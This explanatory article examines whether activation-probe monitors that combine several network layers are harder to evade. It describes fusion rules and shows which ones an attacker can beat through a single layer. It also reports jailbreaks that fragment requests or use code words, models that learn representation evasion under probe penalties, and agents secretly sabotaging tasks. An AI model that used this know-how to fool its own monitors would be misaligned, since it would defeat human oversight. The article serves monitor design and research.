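# Does combining detectors from many network layers make AI monitors harder to evade?

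## Activation monitors and what it means to evade one

An activation monitor is a detector that reads the internal state of a neural network while the network runs. It raises a flag when that state resembles the states that accompany some unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a cyberattack or knowingly lying. Its main attraction is that it adds little computation, because a language model already computes its internal states to produce text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, puts the addition at a few hundred thousand arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), even for a monitor that reads every layer of a mid-sized model. A separate small language model reading the same text would need about 8 billion per token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026)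 reports that Google uses monitors of this kind in its Gemini models.

A monitor that takes little compute is still of little use if the people it should catch can learn to evade it. One possible remedy is to read activations at many layers instead of one, in the hope that an attacker who hides the signs of harm at one layer will leave them detectable at another.

### Layers, activations and probes

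A language model begins by turning each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers: hundreds of them in a small model, and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a sequence of processing steps called layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It reads the vector, computes an update and adds the update to what was there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. If e is the starting vector of a token and u₁, u₂ and so on are the updates that successive layers add, then the stream after layer ℓ is

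h_ℓ = e + u₁ + u₂ + … + u_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, and there is one for every layer at every token position. Part of each layer's update copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Because h_ℓ is a sum, the activations at layers 20 and 21 differ by a single term, and whatever an early layer writes into the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it.

A probe is a small classifier that turns an activation into a score. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear kind for image networks and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine: each takes a reading without disturbing what it measures. For a yes-or-no property such as "this text is harmful", the formula is

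s = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The product w·h multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Adding b shifts this sum up or down to give the logit, which has no upper or lower bound. The function σ maps the logit to a score between 0 and 1, so a logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 3 gives about 0.95 and a logit of −3 about 0.05. To fit the probe, developers collect labeled examples and adjust w and b, leaving the monitored network unchanged, until harmful examples score near 1 and harmless ones near 0.

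The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the score depends only on how far h lies along it. To lower the score, an attacker therefore only has to move h backward along w, and can change h in any perpendicular direction without affecting the score.

A conversation has many tokens, so a monitor also needs to pool its readings across them. Kramár and colleagues compare averages, maxima and learned weightings, all at one layer in the middle of the model. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations of all layers end to end into one vector and fit a single probe to it. Others fit a probe at each layer and combine the scores into one decision using a formula called a fusion rule. Here, "monitor" means the whole system, whether it contains one probe or many.

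### Thresholds and error rates

Developers turn a monitor's score into a decision by choosing a threshold. Suppose a monitor flags every conversation that scores above 0.9. If it flags 100 of 10,000 harmless conversations, its false positive rate is 1%. If it flags 180 of 200 conversations in which a user asks for help with a crime and the model gives it, its recall is 90%.

Now an attacker rewrites the 200 requests to evade the monitor. The monitor flags 120 of them. For 50 of the remaining 80, the model refuses, or misreads the disguised request and returns something useless. It gives real help on the other 30, so the attack success rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%.

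Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would flag more harmless cases as well as more harmful ones, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report both in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses in their test sets.

Even a 1% false positive rate is high in practice, because attacks are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, then out of a million conversations the monitor in the example would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set their thresholds so that a classifier refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. When Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold, they weight false alarms on ordinary traffic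 ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Papers often also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It averages over all thresholds, including many that would be impractical, so a monitor can have a high AUROC but poor recall at a 0.1% false positive rate.

### Who the attacker is

An attack success rate depends on both the monitor and the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask anyone who proposes a defence to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because otherwise no experiment could contradict the claim that the defence works. Four kinds of attacker come up repeatedly in work on monitors.

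The weakest attacker has a fixed set of attacks. These are usually jailbreaks, meaning ways of phrasing a request that get round a model's safeguards, devised for another system or for none in particular. Kramár and colleagues apply each jailbreak from a published list to a set of harmful requests about computer security. Cunningham and colleagues use a set of about 7,000 exchanges produced by human testers. Such attacks are static, meaning they stay the same whichever monitor is being tested. These tests are easy to run and repeat, and a monitor that fails one has a serious problem, but Carlini and colleagues think passing one has very limited value.

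A more dangerous attacker can send requests to the live system and see its responses but not its inner workings. Security researchers call this black-box access. Someone who is refused, changes the wording and tries again is already adapting to the monitor, though they get very little information from each attempt. Anthropic's paid testers work this way, and Cunningham and colleagues measure the testers' effort in attempts and hours.

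White-box attackers know the network, the probes, the weights and the threshold. They can use gradients to calculate how small changes to the input would affect the monitor's score, then choose changes that lower it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that such methods apply directly to images, whose pixels vary continuously. Text is made of discrete tokens, which makes the search harder. Hardly any users of commercial chatbots have this much access, but Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography, tells designers to assume that the enemy knows the design. A defence that withstands a thorough white-box attacker should also withstand weaker ones, but the reverse does not follow. NIST also lists a range of gray-box attackers with partial knowledge, who might know the architecture but not the weights.

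The last attacker is the monitored model itself, after training in which the monitor's output affected the reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, study models that earn reward for solving tasks and lose some of it when a monitor flags them for cheating. Evasion can arise without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward, including cheating that the monitor doesn't flag. Wong et al. distinguish two routes to evasion. In semantic evasion, the model shifts to kinds of cheating that the probe was already bad at detecting. In representation evasion, the model's internal encoding changes so that the same text now produces a lower score.

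An attacker who controls only the input cannot take that second route. A user can produce only the activations that some input causes in the existing network, while training can change which activations an input causes. Applying results about one kind of attacker to the other therefore needs care. A training experiment can also rule out that route. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) run their lie detector on the activations of the original model, not the model being trained, so any evasion they find must come from the wording of the answers.

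The term "adaptive" applies across this list. It describes an attack designed or tuned against the particular monitor under test. White-box attackers have the most information to use, but black-box attackers and training processes can adapt too.

### Evasion has two conditions

To evade a monitor, an attack must avoid being flagged and still produce the harmful behaviour. Without the second condition, a harmless request that went unflagged would count as evasion. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware, which succeeds only if it gets past the virus scanner and still does its damage.

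Disguising a request to evade a monitor can make the model's answers worse, and how much worse depends on the attack. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that scatter a request in fragments and have the model answer in a disguised form. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. An attacker who can evade the monitor only by making the model much less capable gains less than the evasion alone suggests. Careful experiments therefore assess the model's answer as well as whether the monitor flagged the attack. Kramár and colleagues have a language model check that a disguised request still gets a harmful response. Cunningham and colleagues compare the detail in each answer with what an unguarded model would provide, and count an attack as stopped if the monitor flags it at any point while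 the model is writing.

Training experiments need the same check of both score and behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a model, modified so that it no longer refused requests, whose training pushed its activations towards the harmless side of a probe. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, interpreting "bomb" as a very good dish. The probe's score is low in this case because the behaviour is harmless, so it should not count as evasion. The same paper describes runs against a fixed probe in which the activations crossed the probe's boundary but the model kept giving harmful answers. The score alone does not distinguish these runs from the fajita case.

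### The question in testable form

The question about layers can now take a definite shape. At the same false positive rate and the same attacker effort, does a monitor that reads many layers let fewer attacks through than the best monitor that reads one? In symbols, fix a false positive rate α and a budget of effort B, and set every monitor's threshold so that it flags a share α of the same harmless data. Let ASR(M, B) be the attack success rate against monitor M when the attacker spends B on M in particular. The claim for many layers is

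ASR(M_many, B) < ASR(M_best single, B)

The monitors must share the same α, because otherwise the one with more layers might do better only by flagging more inputs of every kind. The attacker must also start afresh on each monitor, because attacks tuned to a single-layer probe and then replayed against a many-layer monitor are static attacks on the second monitor. Finally, the comparison must be with the best single layer, chosen on separate data, because beating an average layer could just mean that some layers are worse places to put a probe.

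Differences in size can also distort a comparison between single-layer and multi-layer monitors. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) point out in *Telling FIBS* that a linear probe can grow by gaining parameters or by reading more of the network. A monitor that reads more layers usually has more parameters too, so a fair test gives the single-layer monitor comparable capacity and the same training examples.

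Effort is the hardest term to define. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes an attack by the attacker's knowledge, the constraints on the attack and the computation it needs, which are reasonable things to hold equal. However, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) warns that if attacks succeed equally often against two defences but take ten seconds against one and one second against the other, the slower defence is no more robust. That seems right for automated attacks, but less obviously so for human testers, who might attempt a 30-hour attack but not a 100-hour one. It is sensible to report the success rate at several levels of effort, up to the point where more effort stops helping. Even then, a low rate may reflect gradient masking, in which the defence disrupts the attacker's search but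 leaves many successful attacks that a better search could find.

A monitor's accuracy on ordinary data can be a poor guide to how hard it is to evade, because an attacker deliberately searches for inputs the monitor misses. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but someone searching for it may find it quickly. Kramár and colleagues found a similar problem in a much less extreme case when they tested two single-layer probes. On plainly worded attacks, a linear probe missed 13.7% and a probe that learns which tokens to weigh missed 10.0%. When they put the requests through published jailbreaks, the linear probe missed 70.5% and the other missed 2.4%.

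A more accurate monitor can even be worse at suppressing cheating when it is used as a penalty in training. Wong and colleagues made artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. One with 70% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors that had been more accurate before training. A model can learn to exploit a real probe's mistakes because the probe repeats them, but random errors have no pattern to learn. Adding layers could therefore improve a monitor's average accuracy without removing the mistakes a model can exploit.

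Biometric systems, which check identity by bodily traits, have faced this problem for much longer. Many combine two or more traits, such as a face and a fingerprint, by feeding several match scores into one fusion rule, and their designers expect forgers. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) records the common belief that a forger would have to fake every trait, and treats it as a hypothesis to test before anyone installs the system. Researchers also keep separate error rates for different kinds of opponent. In *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016) distinguish the share of impostors accepted when they present their own face and finger from the share accepted when they present at least one fake. (A false acceptance in biometrics corresponds to a missed attack on a monitor, not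 to a false positive.) The comparison has an obvious weakness, because a face and a fingerprint are physically separate, while a layer's activations are the previous layer's activations plus one term.

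## Rules for combining scores from several layers

When a monitor has probes at several layers, the rule for combining their scores strongly affects whether an attacker can evade the monitor by fooling one probe or has to fool them all.

One example illustrates most of the rules. Suppose a monitor has probes at layers 10, 20 and 30 of a language model, and a request for help with a crime gives logits of 4, 3 and 2. An attacker then rewords the request, which lowers the layer 10 logit to −7 and leaves the other two unchanged. Real attackers could not rely on the other logits staying the same, because layer 20 builds on layer 10's output, but keeping them fixed here isolates the effect of the combining rule.

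### One probe on the joined activations

Developers can avoid combining scores at all by joining the activations first. If the monitor reads K layers, they lay the K activation vectors end to end and fit one linear probe to the result:

z = w·[h₁; h₂; …; h_K] + b

Cunningham and colleagues do this with every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe is large for a linear one. On a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, w has about 188,000 entries. Cutting w into one block per layer turns the formula into a sum:

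z = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + w_K·h_K + b

Each layer still makes its own contribution, but training sets all the blocks of weights together. The probe can therefore isolate what a single layer added, which separate probes cannot do. If the block for layer 21 is the exact negative of the block for layer 20, everything the two activations share cancels out, leaving only the update from layer 21.

However, training has to fit K times as many weights from the same labeled examples, so the probe can more easily learn chance patterns in the training set. Layers also differ in the typical size of their activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues, who call this approach early fusion, rescale the activations from six layers to a common size before joining them. They then compress the joined vector at each token to a few dozen numbers and classify the transcript from the averages of those numbers and how they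 vary together.

Attacking the plain linear version is the same kind of problem as attacking a probe at one layer. The attacker only needs to lower the sum, however many entries the joined vector has. Nothing limits how negative one layer's contribution can become, so an attacker who can make it negative enough can cancel the evidence from all the other layers.

### Averages of separate probes

The simplest alternative is to fit a probe at each layer, giving logits z₁ to z_K, and take their mean:

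z_mean = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K) / K

The labels are the same as before, but each probe now learns from only one layer's activation, and combining the scores requires no training beyond a threshold. Developers can also weight the scores. The production system of Cunningham and colleagues adds 0.55 times the logit of their probe to 0.45 times the logit of a separate language model that reads the text.

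Each layer needs its own probe because a model usually represents a concept in different directions at different layers. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) measures this in four models with 28 to 34 layers, using steering directions, which are vectors that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. It compares versions of the same direction from different layers by absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors along the same line and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was about 0.5 for versions two layers apart and close to the level of random vectors for versions eight layers apart, but one family of directions, built from descriptions of cautious and reckless characters, still scored 0.4 to 0.5 at 14 to 16 layers apart. Averaging the probes' weight vectors would therefore usually mix nearly unrelated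 directions, while averaging their scores avoids this problem. A model can re-encode the same fact in a new direction, so these differences do not show that distant layers hold independent information.

In the example, the mean of 4, 3 and 2 is 3, so a monitor with a threshold of 1 flags the request. After the attack, the mean is (−7 + 3 + 2)/3, or about −0.67, and the monitor misses the request even though the logits at layers 20 and 30 haven't changed. Any value below −2 at the attacked layer would have been enough. In general, if the mean is m above the threshold, an attacker who changes only one layer's logit must lower it by more than K times m, which is 6 here and would be 64 with 32 layers and the same margin. Adding layers therefore increases the change an attacker needs to make at one layer, but doesn't rule out the attack. Likelihood-ratio fusion, a standard rule in biometrics,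 has the same weakness because it adds the logarithms of ratios that can be arbitrarily small.

Developers can close the route by limiting what each layer contributes. Instead of the logits, they average the scores between 0 and 1 that σ gives:

s_mean = (σ(z₁) + σ(z₂) + … + σ(z_K)) / K

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, use this formula to detect statements that a model has made up. Their method, LayerMix, first cross-validates a probe at every layer. It fits the probe on four-fifths of the training data, measures its AUROC on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until each fifth has been held out once. It then keeps the five layers with the best results, refits their probes on all the training data, and weights them equally. The chosen layers are usually neighbours, such as 17 to 21 in one 7-billion-parameter model. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead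 start with six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. They drop a layer only if its probe's training loss is above 0.6, where guessing would give 0.69, and none of their final probes exceeded that cut-off.

Before the attack, the three bounded scores in the example are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.88, with a mean of 0.94. The attack lowers the score at layer 10 to 0.001 and the mean to about 0.61. Pushing that layer's logit to −700 would still leave the mean at about 0.61, because a score cannot go below 0. With K layers, one layer can lower the mean by at most 1/K.

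A score of 0.61 is enough to catch the attack if the monitor flags anything above 0.5, but not if it flags only scores above 0.7. When the layers' scores are all close to 0 or 1, their mean is roughly the share of layers whose probes flag the input, so the rule works much like a vote. If all the layers start near 1 and the threshold is t, the attacker has to bring more than (1 − t) × K of them down to near 0. With 32 layers, that means at least 17 for a threshold of 0.5, but only 4 for a threshold of 0.9. Strict limits on false positives can force a higher threshold, which reduces the number of layers an attacker must beat.

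The contrast score that Hollinsworth and colleagues use somewhat weakens the cap on how far one layer can move the mean. They score the same transcript twice, once ending in an answer that would be a lie if the model had misbehaved and once ending in an honest admission, and subtract one score from the other. Each layer contributes between −1 and 1, so one of their six layers could in principle move the mean by a third instead of a sixth.

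### The maximum and the conjunction

The maximum rule flags an input if any layer does:

flag if max(z₁, z₂, …, z_K) > t

Taking the maximum requires the same separate probes as taking the mean. In the example, with a threshold of 2.5, the highest logit is 4 before the attack and 3 after it, so the monitor flags both versions. To evade the monitor, the attacker must get every layer's logit below the threshold at once. Pushing a logit further below the threshold doesn't help, so lowering layer 10's to −7 is no better for the attacker than lowering it to 2.4.

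*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies the same logic to a mix of seven safeguards. They include linear probes at layers 8 and 16 of the language model Vicuna-7B, a separate 8-billion-parameter classifier and a filter for improbable text. A refusal by any one of them stops the request, so an attack has to get past all seven.

The conjunction does the opposite, and flags an input only if every layer does:

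flag if min(z₁, z₂, …, z_K) > t

Developers may require every probe to pass its threshold to reduce false alarms, since a harmless input that sets off one probe will often leave another below its threshold. But this rule makes the monitor much less secure. With a threshold of 1.5, the monitor flags the original logits of 4, 3 and 2, but the attacker only needs to lower the logit at layer 30 from 2 to just under 1.5. The attacker can also choose which layer to target, so the monitor is only as hard to evade as its easiest layer. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) points to this weakness in JBShield, a jailbreak detector that flags a prompt only if two different scores both pass their thresholds.

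### What the maximum rule costs in false alarms

Under the maximum rule, a false alarm at any layer is a false alarm for the whole monitor. Suppose each of K layers raises a false alarm on a share a of harmless cases, and that the layers do so independently. The chance that none of them does is (1 − a)^K, so the false positive rate of the monitor is

α = 1 − (1 − a)^K

With 32 layers and a false alarm rate of 1% at each, α is 27.5%, which no service could tolerate. To hold α at 1%, each layer may raise false alarms on a share of only

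a = 1 − 0.99^(1/32) ≈ 0.00031

or about 0.031% of harmless cases, roughly one in 3,200.

A stricter limit on false alarms raises the threshold at each layer, which helps the attacker. If the harmless logits at a layer follow a bell curve, a 1% false alarm rate puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average, and a 0.031% rate puts it 3.42 above. The attacker has to beat 32 layers instead of one, but does not have to lower the logit as far at any of them.

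If the layers are fully dependent, all 32 raise false alarms on exactly the same harmless cases. The monitor's false alarm rate is then the same as each layer's rate, so every layer can keep its 1% threshold. But if the layers also flag exactly the same attacks, the maximum rule catches no more of them than a single probe would.

Real layers lie somewhere in between. For two detectors that make errors at rates p₁ and p₂ on the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the chance that both are wrong as

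p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each of two layers raises false alarms on 1% of harmless cases, the maximum rule raises them on 1.99% when ρ is 0, about 1.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 1% when ρ is 1. If each layer misses 20% of attacks, both miss 4%, 12% and 20% respectively. As the correlation rises, extra layers become cheaper and less useful.

These two correlations can differ, because one is measured on harmless inputs and the other on attacks. The worst case for a developer is a set of layers that raise false alarms at different times but miss the same attacks. Such a monitor raises as many false alarms as one with independent layers, but catches no more attacks than a single layer. A correlation measured on a fixed set of attacks also may not hold for new ones. The formula assumes that both detectors see the same inputs, as Alotaibi and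 Ahmed point out, and an adaptive attacker will look for new inputs that defeat both.

Developers can set the threshold without guessing how dependent the false alarms are. They can run the monitor on harmless data, record the highest logit for each case, and choose the threshold that 1% of cases exceed. Setting each part's threshold separately can produce far more false alarms than intended. Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted the probes and text filters in their set so that each blocked 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. When they ran all seven safeguards together on harmless test prompts, the set refused 83% of them, compared with an estimate of 60% based on each safeguard's separate results. Both figures are far above 1%, partly because some of the safeguards have no adjustable threshold and partly because the 1% setting did not carry over to other kinds of harmless text. The result is weak evidence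 about probes in particular, but it is a good reason to measure the false positive rate of the complete system.

The conjunction flags a case only when every layer does, so each layer can have a lower threshold. With 32 independent layers, each could flag 86.6% of harmless cases and the monitor would still flag only 1%. To evade it, an attacker would have to push one layer's logit below its value for most harmless text. This protection also depends on independence. If the layers are fully dependent, each can flag only 1% of harmless cases, and the attacker needs only to get below an ordinary threshold at the easiest layer.

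### Distance from the normal pattern

All the rules so far treat a low logit as a sign of harmlessness. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the whole combination of scores is. If s is the list of scores for an input, μ the average list for normal inputs and Σ a table of how much each score varies and how each pair varies together, the distance is

d = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

and the monitor flags the input if d exceeds a threshold. The effect of Σ⁻¹ is to count a deviation for more when normal inputs rarely deviate in that way.

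Suppose normal scores at two layers each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between the layers. An input that scores 2 at both layers has a Mahalanobis distance of only 2.05 from the average, because the scores often rise together. If an attacker lowers one score to 0 and leaves the other at 2, the distance rises to 4.59. The input now looks more suspicious, because normal inputs rarely score high at one layer and average at the other. Dependence between layers therefore helps the defender here, although it reduces the value of the maximum rule.

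Derya and Sunar use this rule in a detector they call Representation Trajectory Verification. They read layers 18, 25 and 32 of the 32-layer model Llama-3-8B at the last five tokens of the prompt, which gives 15 scores. Each score is the cosine similarity between the activation and that layer's refusal direction, which is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. They calculate the distance from these scores to the cluster of harmless prompts and to the cluster of openly harmful ones, which the model would normally refuse, and take the smaller distance. If even that distance is large, the prompt resembles neither cluster and is probably a jailbreak.

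Calibration uses 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts and no examples of jailbreaks, which is an advantage when nobody knows what the next attack will look like. But 100 prompts is little data for estimating each table, which contains 120 separate quantities for 15 scores, so Derya and Sunar use a standard correction that pulls the estimate towards a simpler table. They also set the threshold to flag 5% of their calibration prompts, 50 times the rate Cunningham and colleagues use.

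To evade this detector, an attacker must bring all 15 scores close enough to a normal combination. Pushing them too far in the harmless direction also fails, because scores far more harmless than those of ordinary text are unusual too. The detector measures only how unusual the combination is, so it will miss attacks with normal scores and flag harmless prompts with unusual ones.

### Networks that attend across layers

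Developers can also leave the choice of rule to training. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, treat the activations from all the layers as a sequence, in the way a language model treats the words of a sentence. Their probe compresses each activation to 128 numbers and feeds the sequence to a small transformer, together with an extra learned vector that collects the evidence. A linear classifier turns the collected evidence into a score. In its simplest form, and leaving out scaling constants, the attention step is

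a_ℓ = exp(q·k_ℓ) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j)

v = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_K v_K

Here q comes from the collecting vector, and the probe computes the vectors k_ℓ and v_ℓ from layer ℓ. The result is a weighted average, with weights a_ℓ that add up to 1. Unlike the fixed weights in a mean, these weights change with the input, so layer 10 can get the most weight for one response and layer 30 for another.

Such a probe needs labeled examples of both kinds and has far more parameters to fit. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a larger version, the axial probe, which alternates between attending across tokens and across six layers. It has 7.3 million parameters on a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, compared with about 25,000 for six linear probes combined. They trained it on roughly 150,000 transcripts.

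The formula alone does not determine how many layers an attacker must beat. If the probe had learned to weight each layer by the exponential of its logit, it would behave much like the maximum rule. In the running example, the weighted average would fall only from about 3.6 to 2.7, because layer 10 would lose nearly all its weight once its logit was −7. But an attacker can change the weights as well as the evidence. An input that drew 90% of the weight to layer 10, and split the rest evenly, would bring the average down to about −6, which is lower than an equal-weight mean. The axial probe limits its final logit to between −10 and 10, but that does not limit how much any one layer can contribute to it. Only an attack on the trained probe can show which behaviour it has learned.

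### Beating one layer or all of them

The conjunction, the mean of logits and the linear probe on joined activations all let an attacker succeed through one layer. Against the conjunction, the attacker must get that layer's score under its threshold. Against the mean of logits or the linear probe, that layer's contribution must fall far enough to outweigh all the others. The maximum requires the attacker to succeed at every layer, and the Mahalanobis distance requires a normal combination across all layers. With a mean of bounded scores, the number of layers an attacker must beat depends on the threshold. A learned network guarantees neither that one layer is enough nor that the attacker must beat several.

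But having to beat every layer is not always harder for the attacker. Suppose a different rewording lowers all three logits in the example by 1.6, from 4, 3 and 2 to 2.4, 1.4 and 0.4.

| Rule and threshold | Original request (4, 3, 2) | One layer pushed down (−7, 3, 2) | All layers lowered (2.4, 1.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of logits, 1 | 3.00: flagged | −0.67: missed | 1.40: flagged |
| Mean of bounded scores, 0.5 | 0.94: flagged | 0.61: flagged | 0.77: flagged |
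| Maximum, 2.5 | 4.00: flagged | 3.00: flagged | 2.40: missed |
| Conjunction, 1.5 | 2.00: flagged | −7.00: missed | 0.40: missed |

The maximum rule catches the attack on one layer but misses the attack on all of them, while the mean of logits does the reverse. The maximum therefore helps most when a change that fools one layer doesn't affect the others. If the same rewording lowers the logits at every layer, the attacker beats them all without extra work.

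The thresholds in the table are illustrative, and a fair comparison needs equal false positive rates. If harmless logits were independent across the three layers, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a 1% rate would require thresholds of about 1.34 for the mean of logits, 2.71 for the maximum and 0.77 for the mean of bounded scores. The results for the mean of logits and the maximum would stay the same, but the mean of bounded scores would now miss the attack on layer 10, because each of the three layers still determines a third of the total.

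## Gains from extra layers on fixed test sets and in deployed systems

When nobody has tuned an attack to the monitor, reading more layers usually improves detection, and the gain can be largest where a single layer does badly. Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) tested deception probes and found two datasets on which single-layer probes failed. Combining several layers raised AUROC by 29% on one and 78% on the other.

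A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, so a gain of 78% is possible only if the single-layer probe scored 0.56 or lower, and a gain of 29% only if it scored below 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5, so in the first case the single-layer probe was at best slightly better than chance. Extra layers turned a useless monitor into a useful one, but we can learn little from this about how much they add to a single layer that already works.

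Nordby and colleagues also found that the direction separating deceptive from honest activations rotates gradually with depth. If so, the best layer for detecting one kind of deception may be a poor one for detecting another, and a monitor that reads several depths depends less on the choice of any single layer. Gradual rotation also suggests that neighbouring layers hold much the same information, so a monitor probably gains more from adding a distant layer than an adjacent one.

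Changes other than adding layers can also improve a weak probe. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) changes the contrasting instructions that produce a probe's training examples, matching them to particular kinds of deception. This raised the average AUROC across ten datasets by 0.108, or 20.5%, which implies a baseline average of only about 0.53. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer. A developer whose single-layer probe fails might therefore gain more from better training examples than from more layers.

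### Separate probes and joint probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI compared four ways of combining layers. Their training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model should be able to identify as false. Most of the transcripts come from older datasets, with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply.

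The main test, SHADE-Arena, was much less like the training data. In it, AI agents carry out office tasks by calling software tools, and in half of the episodes they also have secret instructions to do something the user did not ask for. For example, one agent has to repay the user's friends after a holiday, but it also schedules a payment of 5,000 to a different account and labels it "resort fees". After each step, the researchers ask the agent whether it did anything the user did not ask for, and subtract the probe's score for the answer "Yes" from its score for "No". The difference should be high once the secret task begins, and low for earlier steps and honest episodes.

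All four probes read the same six layers. Two of them average scores computed separately at each layer, one using linear probes and the other using small neural networks. The early-fusion probe joins the activations before compressing them, and the axial probe attends across both layers and tokens.

On the open-weight model Kimi K3, both joint probes had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.94 for the averaged networks and 0.89 for the averaged linear probes. This means that, given a harmful step and a harmless one, the joint probes scored the harmless step higher about 2% of the time, and the averaged linear probes did so about 11% of the time. On the other larger models, the AUROCs of all four probes were within 0.05 of each other.

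The probes differ more in recall at a fixed false positive rate, and the joint probes do not always have higher recall. The table gives the share of harmful steps that each probe flagged on Kimi K3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra.

| Probe | Kimi K3, 1% false positives | Kimi K3, 5% false positives | Nemotron-3 Ultra, 1% false positives | Nemotron-3 Ultra, 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
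| Averaged linear probes | 16.4% | 45.2% | 45.6% | 78.9% |
| Averaged networks | 30.5% | 60.5% | 39.2% | 78.8% |
| Axial | 61.2% | 85.6% | 29.9% | 62.0% |
| Early fusion | 64.5% | 89.2% | 29.1% | 72.1% |

The simplest method has the worst recall on Kimi K3 and the best on Nemotron-3 Ultra. Even the two joint probes can differ widely. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, at a 1% false positive rate, early fusion caught 73.0% of harmful steps and the axial probe caught 50.3%, although they read the same layers and tokens. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used to measure false positives, so rates could differ in a live service.

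The joint probes' advantage on Kimi K3 may come from reading more tokens rather than from reading the layers jointly. They read every token of the added question and answer, while the separate probes read only one token. Tuning may also matter, because the researchers chose training settings on the Qwen model and reused them elsewhere. On Kimi K3, those settings gave the small networks an average AUROC of 0.917 on held-out training data, while the best settings gave 0.946. Probe size is a less likely explanation, because the averaged networks have 11.0 million parameters on Kimi K3 and the early-fusion probe has 5.5 million.

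The researchers also checked whether the transcript format was responsible, since the text that the probes read includes earlier reasoning for Kimi K3 but normally not for the other models. When they included it for Nemotron-3 as well, the joint probes still did no better than the averages.

The gap on Kimi K3 reappeared in BashArena, a second set of agent tasks. The joint probes scored between 0.97 and 0.99 with each of three follow-up questions, while the averages scored between 0.73 and 0.85. The choice of method hardly mattered on a test of false answers to politically sensitive questions, where all four probes scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

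All four methods read six layers, so these results cannot show how much the agent monitors gained from reading more than one layer. The closest comparison uses held-out FIBS transcripts. On the Qwen model, the joint probes had AUROCs of at least 0.997, while the six linear probes averaged 0.925 when scored separately. The difference is large, but it is measured against the average layer instead of the best one, on data much like the training set.

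The study by Hollinsworth and colleagues is good evidence that probes can detect sabotage by agents that are not specifically trying to evade the probes. The agents had something to hide, but the study did not test an attacker who knew about the probes, and nobody searched for behaviour that would lower the probes' scores.

### Anthropic's all-layer probe

Cunningham and colleagues directly compared different numbers of layers while redesigning Anthropic's safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous safeguards used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Testers evaded them by splitting a question into fragments and scattering these through, for example, a computer program, or by having the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless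 by itself.

The new classifiers classify each answer together with the prompt. A probe can do this with little compute, because the activations at each token of the answer carry information from the prompt. However, it has to score the answer while the model is still generating it, and its training labels apply only to whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to explain how to make a weapon, ordinary training would push the probe's score for that paragraph towards 0.5, because the same text appears once with a harmful label and once with a harmless one.

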